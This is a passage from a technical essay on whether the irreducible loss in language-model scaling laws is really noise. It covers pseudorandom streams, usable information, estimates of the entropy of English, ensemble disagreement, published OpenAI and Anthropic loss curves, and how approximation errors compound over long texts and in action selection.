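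The loss also depends on the unit of measurement. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so a loss of 2 nats per token is 0.60 bits per character if the average token has 4.8 characters, and 0.72 if it has 4. Scheibner and colleagues compared their models per character for this reason. The comparison is still not perfectly fair, because a window of 4,096 tokens holds about 20,000 characters of context with the longer tokens and 16,000 with the shorter ones.

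*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes the irreducible loss to information that is relevant to the output but absent from the input. Some of this information can be supplied, for instance by letting the model look up a document. Some has no fixed value, as when the right ending for a story depends on the reader's taste, and then no extra input can help. On this account, arithmetic and formal proofs have no irreducible loss, since the question determines the answer. The entropy of the answer given the question is indeed zero, but a predictor still has to work the answer out.

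### A stream that only looks random

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long stream that passes every feasible test of randomness. Suppose each document in a corpus is a million bits from such a generator, with a fresh 256-bit seed each time. The seed determines the document, so the document's entropy is at most 256 bits, or 0.000256 bits per bit of text. A predictor with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and discard those whose output doesn't match the document so far. After a few hundred bits, it could almost certainly predict the rest of the document exactly.

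A feasible predictor can only guess. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a stream passes all polynomial-time tests exactly when no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Every feasible predictor therefore loses about one bit per bit, or 0.693 nats. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They do if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, which modern cryptography also assumes.)

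If someone trained networks of many sizes on this corpus, the loss would be about 0.693 nats at every size and for every amount of data. A scaling law fitted to these losses would have model and data terms of zero and an E of 0.693. Yet almost all of this loss would be approximation error rather than noise, because no network of feasible size can compute the true predictions.

The curve would look the same if the documents were numbered pieces of one long stream from a single seed. A network could then store the seed in its weights and compute every bit, so the hypothesis class would contain a perfect predictor. But training would have to discover the seed, and any feasible method for doing so would break the generator. As with the secret parities, the loss would come from training's failure to find the right weights, even though they exist.

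Real corpora contain small amounts of similar material. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) mentions configuration files with randomly generated keys and hashes. A hash is a fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file. If a web page prints a file followed by its 256-bit hash, the hash has zero entropy given the file, and an ordinary program can compute it almost instantly. A language model predicting the hash in single passes would probably incur a loss of close to 256 bits, whatever its size.

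People use "irreducible" for the entropy of the source, for the lowest loss any predictor can reach under some limit, and for the constant in a fitted curve. The table compares the first two, in bits per symbol.

| Source | Limit on the predictor | Entropy given the whole past | Best loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | None | 1 | 1 |
| Memory coin | Can't see earlier flips | 0.47 | 1 |
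| Thue–Morse sequence | Sees the last 100 symbols | 0 | 0.01 |
| Pseudorandom stream | Feasible computation | 0.0003 | 1 |

At best, the constant in a scaling law fitted to well-trained models would equal the value in the last column. In practice, it can be higher or lower because it is an extrapolation.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the best loss under a limit formally. They start from a predictive family V, the set of predictors an observer can use, which is in effect a hypothesis class. The predictive V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected loss that members of V can reach (or come arbitrarily close to) when they see X. The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which seeing X lowers the best loss:

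I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, these become Shannon's entropy and information. For a smaller family the entropy is at least as high, and the difference H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X) is the approximation error.

They illustrate the definition with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they contain almost no usable information for a family of predictors that can't decrypt them. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, whereas processing can never increase Shannon's information. A chain of thought also creates usable information. The written steps of a cup-shuffling problem add nothing to what the question already determines, but they make the answer available to a network that couldn't compute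 it in one pass.

Usable information is also easier to measure than Shannon's version, which is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that if V isn't too complex, the error of an estimate of usable information from n samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Later work applies the idea to single examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this pointwise version, in which a negative value indicates that the model would have done better on that example by ignoring the input.

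Finzi and colleagues add a charge for the size of the predictor. Among all programs that run within T steps, they choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + expected loss on the data,

with both measured in bits. They call the length of the chosen program the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer. For n pseudorandom bits from a k-bit seed, Shannon's entropy is k, but they prove that the time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers is almost n and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. To such an observer, the stream is just like a series of fair coin flips.

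Other limits would give different values. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the gap between fixed-depth circuits and variable-depth computations, such as those with a chain of thought, may matter for machine learning. They also mention restricting the programs to models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. The constant in a scaling law corresponds most closely to this last restriction.

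### Misfit that doesn't shrink

The universal approximation theorems show that, for a fixed window, networks of unlimited size can come arbitrarily close to the true conditional probabilities, so the best loss must eventually fall to the conditional entropy. In the pseudorandom example, though, the loss falls only when the network is large enough to search 2²⁵⁶ seeds. The true curve stays flat at one bit for every size that anyone could build and drops somewhere far beyond. A curve fitted to feasible sizes would stay flat, so even its limit for infinite N could differ from the loss of an infinitely large network.

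Since E takes in any error that doesn't shrink across the fitted sizes, a scaling law can't certify that large networks are approximately realizable. Such errors can come from a short window, too little serial computation or a training method that fails in the same way at every size. (The loss on a coin that always defeats the learner's forecast would end up in E too.)

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) give a realistic example in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They trained transformers with only two layers and a window of 100 tokens on educational web text, varying the network's width and the amount of data. The resulting scaling law looks much like the ones for large models. The exponent for N is 0.365, close to the 0.35 in the refit of the Chinchilla data, and E is 2.80 nats per token. But none of these networks can use anything more than 100 tokens back, or perform more than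 two layers of computation in a pass. Both limits are the same at every width, so the loss they add is part of the 2.80 nats, and the shape of the curve doesn't show how much they add.

Barkeshli and colleagues use fitted constants as a rough proxy for a dataset's entropy, but they point out that natural language has no intrinsic entropy, because no true generative model underlies it. A corpus is a finite collection of texts, so its entropy depends on an assumption about which other texts people could have written, and with what probability.

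Loss that looks nearly fixed can also turn out to be reducible. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the later rate, the loss falls more in nine months than in five years at the earlier one. If training computation grows by a constant factor each year, the loss should fall more slowly each year under a power law with a fixed floor. The models differ in design, data and computation, so the break doesn't show which of these had been limiting progress. But the slow decline before 2026 didn't mean that little reducible loss was left.

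### The reply from successful forecasts

Defenders of scaling laws can answer that the fits predict accurately. Gadre and colleagues' forecast was accurate for a run with 300 times the computation of the runs they fitted. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which scientists discovered empirically and explained only later. It takes the predictability of loss as a strong sign that a simple explanation exists. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

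All of this can be true even if E isn't noise, because a forecast of the total loss doesn't depend on what the constant consists of. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a small neural network to the reconstructed Chinchilla losses instead of the usual formula. This network has no E, model term or data term, yet its average squared error on held-out runs was just over half that of the Chinchilla law. The regularity that *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes also holds within an architectural family, so it describes what that family can learn.

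Agreement between different families of models is better evidence for the noise reading. Cagnetta and colleagues got nearly the same curve of loss against context length from two kinds of transformer, from Mamba (a network that isn't a transformer) and from a method that counts phrases. They conclude that the curve is a property of the text. In the tests by Scheibner and colleagues, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters of context. If a floor came from a quirk of one architecture, other architectures should have different floors, so agreement rules out limits peculiar to one design. It doesn't rule out limits that all the designs share. Every architecture would also agree on the pseudorandom stream, at one bit per bit, because they all lack the computation to do better.

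Good calibration doesn't show that a model is close to the true distribution either. A predictor that assigns 50% probability to every pseudorandom bit is perfectly calibrated, even though the bits are deterministic. Scheibner and colleagues compared each model's actual loss with the uncertainty implied by its probabilities, and for three of the four models the two matched closely at long contexts. They note that this would happen if the models were very close to the true distribution, but that other explanations are possible.

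No one can prove from the text alone that the remaining loss is noise. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given formal system has a constant L such that the system can't prove, for any specific string, that the shortest program producing it is longer than L. L is often no more than a few thousand, even though nearly all long strings have no short program. Proving a higher floor would require knowledge of how the text was produced, such as the physics of a coin whose flips someone recorded. Showing that a proposed floor is too high is much easier, because one predictor with a lower loss on the same text is enough.

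## How far current models are from the irreducible loss

If premise 3 is right, nearly all the remaining loss of a large enough model is noise. To check this for a current model, one would subtract the lowest possible loss on some text from the model's loss on the same text. The model's loss is easy to measure, but researchers know the lowest possible loss only roughly, and their uncertainty about it is as large as some estimates of the difference.

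### Estimates of the entropy of English

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon showed people 100 letters of a passage and had them guess the next one until they got it right. The possible answers were the 26 letters and the space, and the first guess was right about 80% of the time. The list of how many guesses each letter took contains all the information in the text, because a second person who guesses in exactly the same way could use it to reconstruct the passage. The entropy of the list, 1.3 bits per letter, is therefore an upper limit on the entropy of the text. Shannon also derived a lower limit of 0.6 bits, assuming that people guess letters in their true order of probability.

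In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead of guessing it, since the way someone divides a stake among the letters reveals how likely they think each one is. This also gave about 1.3 bits per character. In 1992 a statistical model of three-word sequences by Peter Brown and colleagues needed 1.75 bits per character on text with capitals and punctuation. Large language models do much better. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, or 0.66 bits per byte. (In plain English text, a byte is one character.) Chinchilla had trained on Wikipedia, though, so memorization may account for some of this.

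Except for Shannon's lower limit, each of these figures is a predictor's loss, which equals the entropy plus a KL divergence of unknown size. Researchers can instead estimate the entropy by extrapolating scaling laws. The values of E fitted to the Chinchilla runs range from 1.69 to 1.91 nats per token, or 0.5 to 0.7 bits per character if a token averages four or five characters.

Shannon's 0.6 bits is in the middle of that range, but this is weak confirmation because his limit applies to a reader who sees only 100 letters. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web text, extra context still helps at about 10,000 letters.

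### A floor for recent web text

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the losses of 77 public checkpoints (saved versions of models) and 98 small models that predict one character at a time. They used the same text and the same assumed irreducible loss for all of them. The text came from web pages collected in August 2026, which reduces the chance that the models had seen it in training.

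They set the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits, and repeated the analysis with floors from 0.260 to 0.334 nats. For each family of models, they then fitted

L(N) = 0.317 + A/N^η.

Unlike the fits to the Chinchilla runs, this fit assumes a value for the irreducible loss instead of estimating it. The exponent η ranged from 0.164 for the character-level models to 0.313 for Delphi, a public model family. If the assumed irreducible loss is right, a tenfold increase in parameters therefore removes 31% to 51% of the reducible loss.

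The study's main question was how much of this reducible loss can be detected without knowing the irreducible loss. If several models disagree about the next token, at least one of them must be wrong, but errors that all the models share can't be detected this way.

### Why capacity error is invisible

The coin learner is an extreme example when it faces the memory coin, which is outside its hypothesis class. After 10,000 flips, nearly all of its weight is on a few neighbouring coins close to 0.50, which make almost identical predictions. They disagree by about 0.00005 nats per flip, so the learner's own estimate is that it has almost nothing left to learn, but its reducible loss is actually 0.368 nats per flip.

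A Bayesian method applied to a network has the same limitation. It measures how much predictions differ across many settings of the weights within one architecture. If the architecture can't represent some pattern, every setting misses it, and comparing them won't reveal it. For simple models with independent data, the spread of the posterior (the learner's distribution over parameters after seeing the data) shrinks in proportion to 1/D even when the class doesn't contain the truth. So more data makes a misspecified learner more confident without removing its approximation error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that this result doesn't apply directly to neural networks, where many different weight settings compute the same function.

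They measured the detectable part by combining models into ensembles. An ensemble here averages its members' log probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The average reducible loss of the members then splits exactly in two:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E).

The first bracket equals the average KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to each member's, so it is zero when the members agree. One can calculate it without knowing the true distribution, but calculating the second bracket requires that knowledge.

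Suppose one model predicts that a coin will land heads 50% of the time, another predicts 60%, and the true figure is 70%. Their average reducible loss is 0.052 nats. An ensemble of the two predicts about 55%, which saves 0.005 nats and so reveals only a tenth of the reducible loss. The rest remains because both predictions are too low, which comparing them can't show.

Checking calibration also does little to show how far models are from the irreducible loss. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of 45 public checkpoints to match observed frequencies, the loss fell by less than 0.34%. The models were therefore already well calibrated, but a well-calibrated model can still be far from the true distribution.

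### Two rates of decline

The members of the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi ensembles differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. For Qwen, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired models of similar size from two generations. They scaled up the measured disagreement to estimate the disagreement in a very large ensemble, then fitted separate power laws to the visible and invisible parts. The table gives the exponents on parameter count, so a larger number means a faster decline.

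| Family | Total reducible loss | Visible part | Invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.191 | 0.138 or 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.253 | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.222 and 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 0.313 | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Character-level models | 0.164 | 0.082 | 0.170 |

(The study gives two values for Pythia's visible exponent, from two versions of the analysis.)

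The invisible part falls faster than the visible part in every family. This supports the argument from scale, because the invisible part contains the approximation error that all members of a family share. But it still falls slowly. To cut it tenfold, a Delphi model would need about 1,200 times as many parameters, and a character-level model about 760,000 times as many.

The invisible part includes estimation error as well as approximation error. Models trained on the same corpus all lack the facts that it leaves out, and this is estimation error. A weakness common to all the training runs would also be invisible. Conversely, some approximation error can show up as disagreement, because an average of several networks may be a function that no single network of that size can represent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues only loosely identify the invisible part with limited capacity.

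The visible part changes little with more data. In the character-level models, disagreement hardly changed beyond 25 bytes of training text per parameter. It declined most slowly on the tokens hardest to predict. On specialized material such as chess games and computer-checkable proofs, disagreement could be several times higher than on ordinary web text.

Methods that need less compute detect even less of the error. Two copies of a model that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than independent runs do. If only the last tenth of training is separate, they disagree about 82% less. Many practical Bayesian methods consider only networks close to a single trained one, so their reported uncertainty probably leaves out much of the disagreement between independent runs, as well as all of the error those runs share.

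If these rates continue, the visible share of the reducible loss will grow with size, and at some scale several smaller models should beat one large model with the same total number of parameters. In the experiments, most ensembles still did worse than the single large model. The fits also do not determine the long-run behaviour. A single power law for the total reducible loss matches the data about as well as two separate laws for its parts, but it cannot hold indefinitely alongside the law for disagreement, because the visible share would eventually exceed 100%.

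### How much depends on the floor

Disagreement between models doesn't depend on E, so changing the floor would not affect the exponents for the visible part, but it would change the other two columns. The floors in the study span 0.074 nats per byte, or about 0.3 nats per token for four-byte tokens. That is more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under either the published constants (0.25) or the refit (0.16), though the comparison is rough because Chinchilla's figures come from different text.

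In a hypothetical example, one model has a loss of 0.50 nats per byte, and another with ten times as many parameters has a loss of 0.40.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss of the larger model | Exponent for total reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 0.066 | 0.40 |
| 0.317 | 0.083 | 0.34 |
| 0.260 | 0.140 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.10 |

Within the study's range, the larger model's distance from the truth varies by a factor of two. A floor of zero is extreme for models with a limited context window, but it shows how much the assumed floor matters. The exponent of 0.10 in the last row is lower than most of the visible exponents in the previous table. If the total declined that slowly, the invisible part would decline more slowly than the visible part, and the study's main result would reverse.

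Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor their most important limitation. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a large model in place of the truth, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen family. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families. This check doesn't require choosing a floor, but it can't detect errors that the large model shares with the smaller ones, and those errors matter most for premise 3.

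### OpenAI's curve

None of the models in that study is from OpenAI or Anthropic, but both companies published their own loss curves in late 2026, each measured on its own dataset. Pachocki reported OpenAI's as log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. On OpenAI's held-out code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both curves, lists 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. GPT-3.5 therefore gave the correct next token a geometric-mean probability of 37%, and the unreleased model gives it 48%.

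Progress along this curve was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models improved greatly in other ways, and o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o at the same loss. Cotra and Denain of the evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the released models, with a break in February 2026, and calculated a sevenfold acceleration, from 0.022 to 0.156 nats a year. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, and the steep part covers only nine months.

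The several explanations for the break have different implications for premise 3. Mowshowitz takes the curve as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing power that it hadn't been able to exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default hypothesis. If it is right, the steep decline is partly a one-off catch-up.

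The result could also be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this. Mowshowitz doubts it but can't rule it out, because the held-out dataset is small. GPT-4o also changed how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on this code, each one is harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a higher loss per token. That would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve look flatter than it should, but it couldn't by itself produce a steep decline in 2026.

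The choice of training text also matters. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. A model trained on more code will probably do better on a test made of code, whatever its size. That improvement would come from better coverage of one kind of text, and the model might be no closer to the irreducible loss on other kinds.

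### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on December 4, 2026. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model from November, or about 0.043 a year. The second rate is probably too high, because it counts from Mythos Preview's release to the date of an unreleased model. Mythos Preview existed for some time before its release, so the true interval is longer than seven months.

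According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR also sees Anthropic's losses falling faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

The loss levels on the two curves aren't comparable, because the datasets differ and the units may too. The proportional declines can be compared, but only roughly. OpenAI's loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

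Neither curve isolates the effect of model size. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of date. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has partly disclosed this computation for Claude, saying that most of the models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If these also account for much of the fall in loss, the curves are weak evidence about the model term A/N^α, which assumes a fixed recipe.

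### Falling loss without a published floor

Neither company has published an estimate of the irreducible loss for its dataset, and an estimate for other text can't replace one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assume an irreducible loss of 0.317 nats per byte for web pages, which would be 0.95 to 1.27 nats per token at three or four bytes per token. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code, so the irreducible loss for code must be lower, presumably because code is more repetitive than web text.

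Even if we don't know the irreducible loss, a later model's loss gives a lower bound on an earlier model's reducible loss. If OpenAI scored all its models in a comparable way, GPT-3.5's reducible loss on this code was at least 0.26 nats, because the newest model's loss of 0.732 nats is lower by that amount. The newest model has no successor to compare it with, so its own reducible loss could be anything from zero to 0.732 nats. The next table shows what it would be for four possible values of the irreducible loss.

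| Floor for OpenAI's dataset | Reducible loss of the newest model | Share of GPT-3.5's reducible loss eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 89% |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 53% |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 37% |
| 0 | 0.73 | 26% |

The published losses are equally consistent with the first and last rows of the table. In the first row, OpenAI's best model has an average error of 0.03 nats per token, which makes it approximately realizable on this dataset for most purposes. In the last row, three quarters of the original distance to the irreducible loss remains.

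At the recent pace of 0.156 nats a year, the newest model's successors would reach a loss of 0.5 in about a year and a half and zero in less than five years, so the decline must slow before then. A slowdown wouldn't show where the irreducible loss is, though, because the loss also plateaued near 0.9 before 2026, and the newest model's loss is about 0.17 nats below that.

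## Which guarantees survive approximate realizability

The best current models may be a few hundredths of a nat per token from the irreducible loss, or more than ten times as far. Premise 4 of the argument from scale, that theorems assuming no gap should still be nearly true if the gap is small, holds for only some theorems. A bound on average prediction error usually gets worse by about the size of the gap, but bounds on long texts, or on the results of a learner's own choices, can get worse by thousands of times the gap or fail altogether.

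### Errors add up along a text

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. KL divergences therefore add up along a text of H tokens:

KL(whole text) = KL(token 1) + KL(token 2) + … + KL(token H),

where each term is an average over the true distribution of the preceding tokens. An error of 0.08 nats per token, about the size of Chinchilla's model term, comes to 80 nats over 1,000 tokens. The true distribution then gives typical human text e⁸⁰ times as much probability as the model does, which is more than 10³⁴.

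*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses this total to limit how bad generated text can be. If each text is scored between 0 and 1, the model's average score can fall short of the true distribution's by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the total for the whole text. At 0.08 nats per token, this limit reaches 1 after 25 tokens, so it is useless for longer texts. To keep the shortfall below 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, the error would have to be below 0.00002 nats per token. The model term gets that small at about 3 × 10²¹ parameters under the published Chinchilla constants.

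The limit holds for every possible judge, including one who marks a text down for any detectable difference from human writing. A model's 80 nats could come from punctuation habits that no reader minds. We can't tell from the loss alone whether that is the case or the text is getting steadily worse.

### Bayesian learners outside their class

A Bayesian learner's total excess loss has a fixed limit if its class contains the truth. If the nearest member is instead ε nats per observation from the truth, the same proof limits the expected excess after n observations to

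ln(1/w) + nε,

where w is the prior probability of that member. Suppose the learner with 99 coins faces a coin that lands heads 70.3% of the time. The nearest member is the 0.70 coin, at a KL divergence of only 0.00002 nats per flip. The learner is about 26 nats behind the truth after a million flips and about 21,500 after a billion. Had the true coin been in the class, the learner would never have been more than 4.6 nats behind. Its forecast of the next flip is still excellent, so the growing total matters only for purposes that depend on the whole sequence.

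If the nearest member of the class is far from the true source, a best-in-class guarantee can be of very little use. For example, when a source alternates between blocks of heads and tails, each twice as long as the last, the coin learner never settles. Laplace's rule, which a Bayesian with equal initial weight on all biases would use, gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. The rule favours the wrong side for the first third of every block, and its average loss keeps swinging between about 0.637 and 0.693 nats per flip.

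Yet the rule's total loss is never more than ln(n + 1) above that of any fixed coin, which is 13.8 nats after a million flips. In the long run the best fixed coin is the fair one, because every other coin's average loss repeatedly rises above the fair coin's 0.693. But the fair coin doesn't help predict this source, while expecting each flip to repeat the last one would be wrong only about 20 times in a million.

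Learners behave better when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that the posterior then concentrates near the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The proof assumes that the prior puts enough weight near that member and that the class is not too complex. Under their conditions, for example, a learner that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still find the right curve through its data.

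Convergence can be slow, however. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a learner that has only two coins to choose from, with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, the learner has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of favouring the wrong coin after 50 flips. If it is 0.6, the 0.8 coin is still closer, but the chance of favouring the 0.2 coin is about 10%. If the true coin is fair, both coins are equally bad, but the learner still comes to favour one strongly. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of 2²⁰⁰ to 1 for one of the two coins.

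The main experiments use linear regression. The output depends on four variables, and the learner compares models with up to 50. Every model assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, but half the data points have no noise. The class contains the right curve, and the prior gives it substantial weight, but the learner prefers models with too many variables and predicts badly until it has a great deal of data. Allowing up to 100 variables delays the recovery much further. When the noise assumption is correct, the extra variables do no harm.

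This complicates the argument from scale, which assumes that a larger class is better because its nearest member is closer to the truth. A larger misspecified class also contains more bad members that can fit the data by chance. However, Grünwald and van Ommen chose their data to produce this failure, and nobody has shown that large networks trained by gradient descent fail in the same way.

The log loss did not reveal the problem, because a Bayesian mixture of members can have a lower log loss than any single member. On a fair coin, an equal mixture of coins with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.693 nats per flip, compared with 0.916 for either coin alone. In the regression experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen trace the large squared errors to such a mixture, which had a lower log loss than the best member. They propose giving each observation less weight than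 Bayes' rule does, and they estimate how much less from the data. The problem would also disappear if the class contained every mixture of its members, but that is impractical for ordinary regression.

### When training picks the wrong model

Log loss can also favour a model that generates worse text. Suppose each document records 1,000 coin flips. In one document in 10,000 every flip is heads, and in the others the flips are fair. Model A treats all documents as fair flips. Model B handles the all-heads documents correctly, but in the others it gives heads a probability of 50.5%.

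Model A loses about 684 nats on each all-heads document, which averages to 0.068 nats across all documents. Model B loses an average of 0.050 nats, so training on unlimited data would select B. But A's output is almost perfect, since it lacks only the all-heads documents, which make up 0.01% of the total. A judge who passes documents with at most 502 heads would pass 56% of real documents and 44% of B's. If each document had 100,000 flips, A's output would be as good as before and training would still select B, but a similar judge would pass 94% of real documents and 6% of B's.

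Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this effect, known as error amplification. They measure the difference between two distributions over texts by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all texts of (√p − √q)². The largest possible shortfall in a judge's average score is at most the square root of this number. If the truth is one of M models and there are n training texts, then with probability 1 − δ the squared distance after training is at most

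2 ln(M/δ)/n,

however long the texts are. If the truth is not in the class, the length H can matter a great deal. In some cases the best model is at a squared distance of ε², but log-loss training picks one at about Hε², up to the point where the two distributions barely overlap.

The amplification is at most about H ln W, where W limits how far a model can underestimate the probability of any token. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every method that sums per-token losses has a worst-case factor at least proportional to H. Their proof uses a case where the best model's error is exponentially small, so it doesn't establish what happens when the error is more realistic. A method that compares the probabilities of whole texts keeps the factor constant but is computationally impractical. For a simple class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues show under a standard cryptographic assumption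 that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as texts get longer.

Xu and colleagues reply that the amplification comes from the choice of distance. At any length, the total KL divergence of a model trained with log loss is at most a constant factor times that of the best member, plus an estimation error that grows with length but shrinks with more data. The coin documents are consistent with both results, because B is better by KL divergence and A is better by the judge's score. KL divergence is the natural measure of what training optimizes, but someone who wants good generated text has reason to care more about the score. Xu and colleagues also note that the best member's own divergence typically grows with length, so staying within a constant factor of it doesn't keep the total small.

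Measurements on real models suggest that the problem persists at scale. When a model generates text, it reads its own earlier output, which may differ from anything in its training data. The resulting drift is the difference between the model's uncertainty about its own next token and its loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* introduced a bound on this drift. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give it as ε + √(εt), where ε is the model's KL divergence from the truth and t is the number of tokens generated so far. If ε is 0.08 nats per token, the bound allows a drift of 9 nats by the thousandth token. This barely restricts the drift, since a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has an uncertainty of only 10.8 nats.

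Cao and colleagues measured the drift in four families of base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the models' uncertainty about their own text kept rising. A model ten times larger drifted about half as much on code, but only about 11% less on encyclopedia articles and stories. The Chinchilla law's model-size term falls by 54% for the same increase in size. The researchers suggest rare words and ideas are responsible, because a larger corpus always contains new ones that the model sees only once.

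Instruction-tuned models can write long, coherent texts. Cao and colleagues found that this tuning lowers the models' uncertainty but raises their loss on human text, so they gain this ability partly by moving away from the distribution that pretraining approximates.

### Choosing actions

Approximation errors can do more harm when the learner chooses actions, because its choices determine which errors matter. Suppose there are a million actions, each described by 11,053 numerical features, and the learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. One unknown action has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that for suitable features, some weighted sum is within 0.1 of the true reward for every action. Even so, the learner needs about 500,000 tries on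 average to find the action with reward 1.

If the weighted sum were exact, 11,053 well-chosen tries would reveal all the weights and hence the best action. The rewards of the other actions would contain a little information about which action is best. An error of 0.1 is enough to remove that information, so every try returns zero until the learner happens to try the best action.

The learner can do much better if it accepts a larger error. With d features and an error of at most ε for every action, about 4d ln ln d + 16 tries are enough to find an action whose reward is within roughly

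2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. For 100 features and an error of 0.001, that means a shortfall of 0.03 after about 630 tries. Getting down to a small multiple of ε can take a number of tries that grows exponentially with d.

This multiplier doesn't appear in ordinary prediction, where the average squared error is of order d/n + ε² if new cases come from the same distribution as the n training cases. But a learner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward is likely to pick one whose reward it has overestimated.

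The multiplier is larger when actions have delayed effects. In reinforcement learning with a discount factor γ, a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. Lattimore and colleagues prove a limit on the shortfall of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², where d is the number of features. For 100 features and a γ of 0.99, that is 100,000ε, ignoring constants. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) found in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that errors of order √(H/d) can force the learner to make exponentially many attempts at a task of H steps. For 100 steps and a million features, that is an error of about 0.01. This holds even if the learner knows exactly how its actions change the situation and has only the rewards left to learn.

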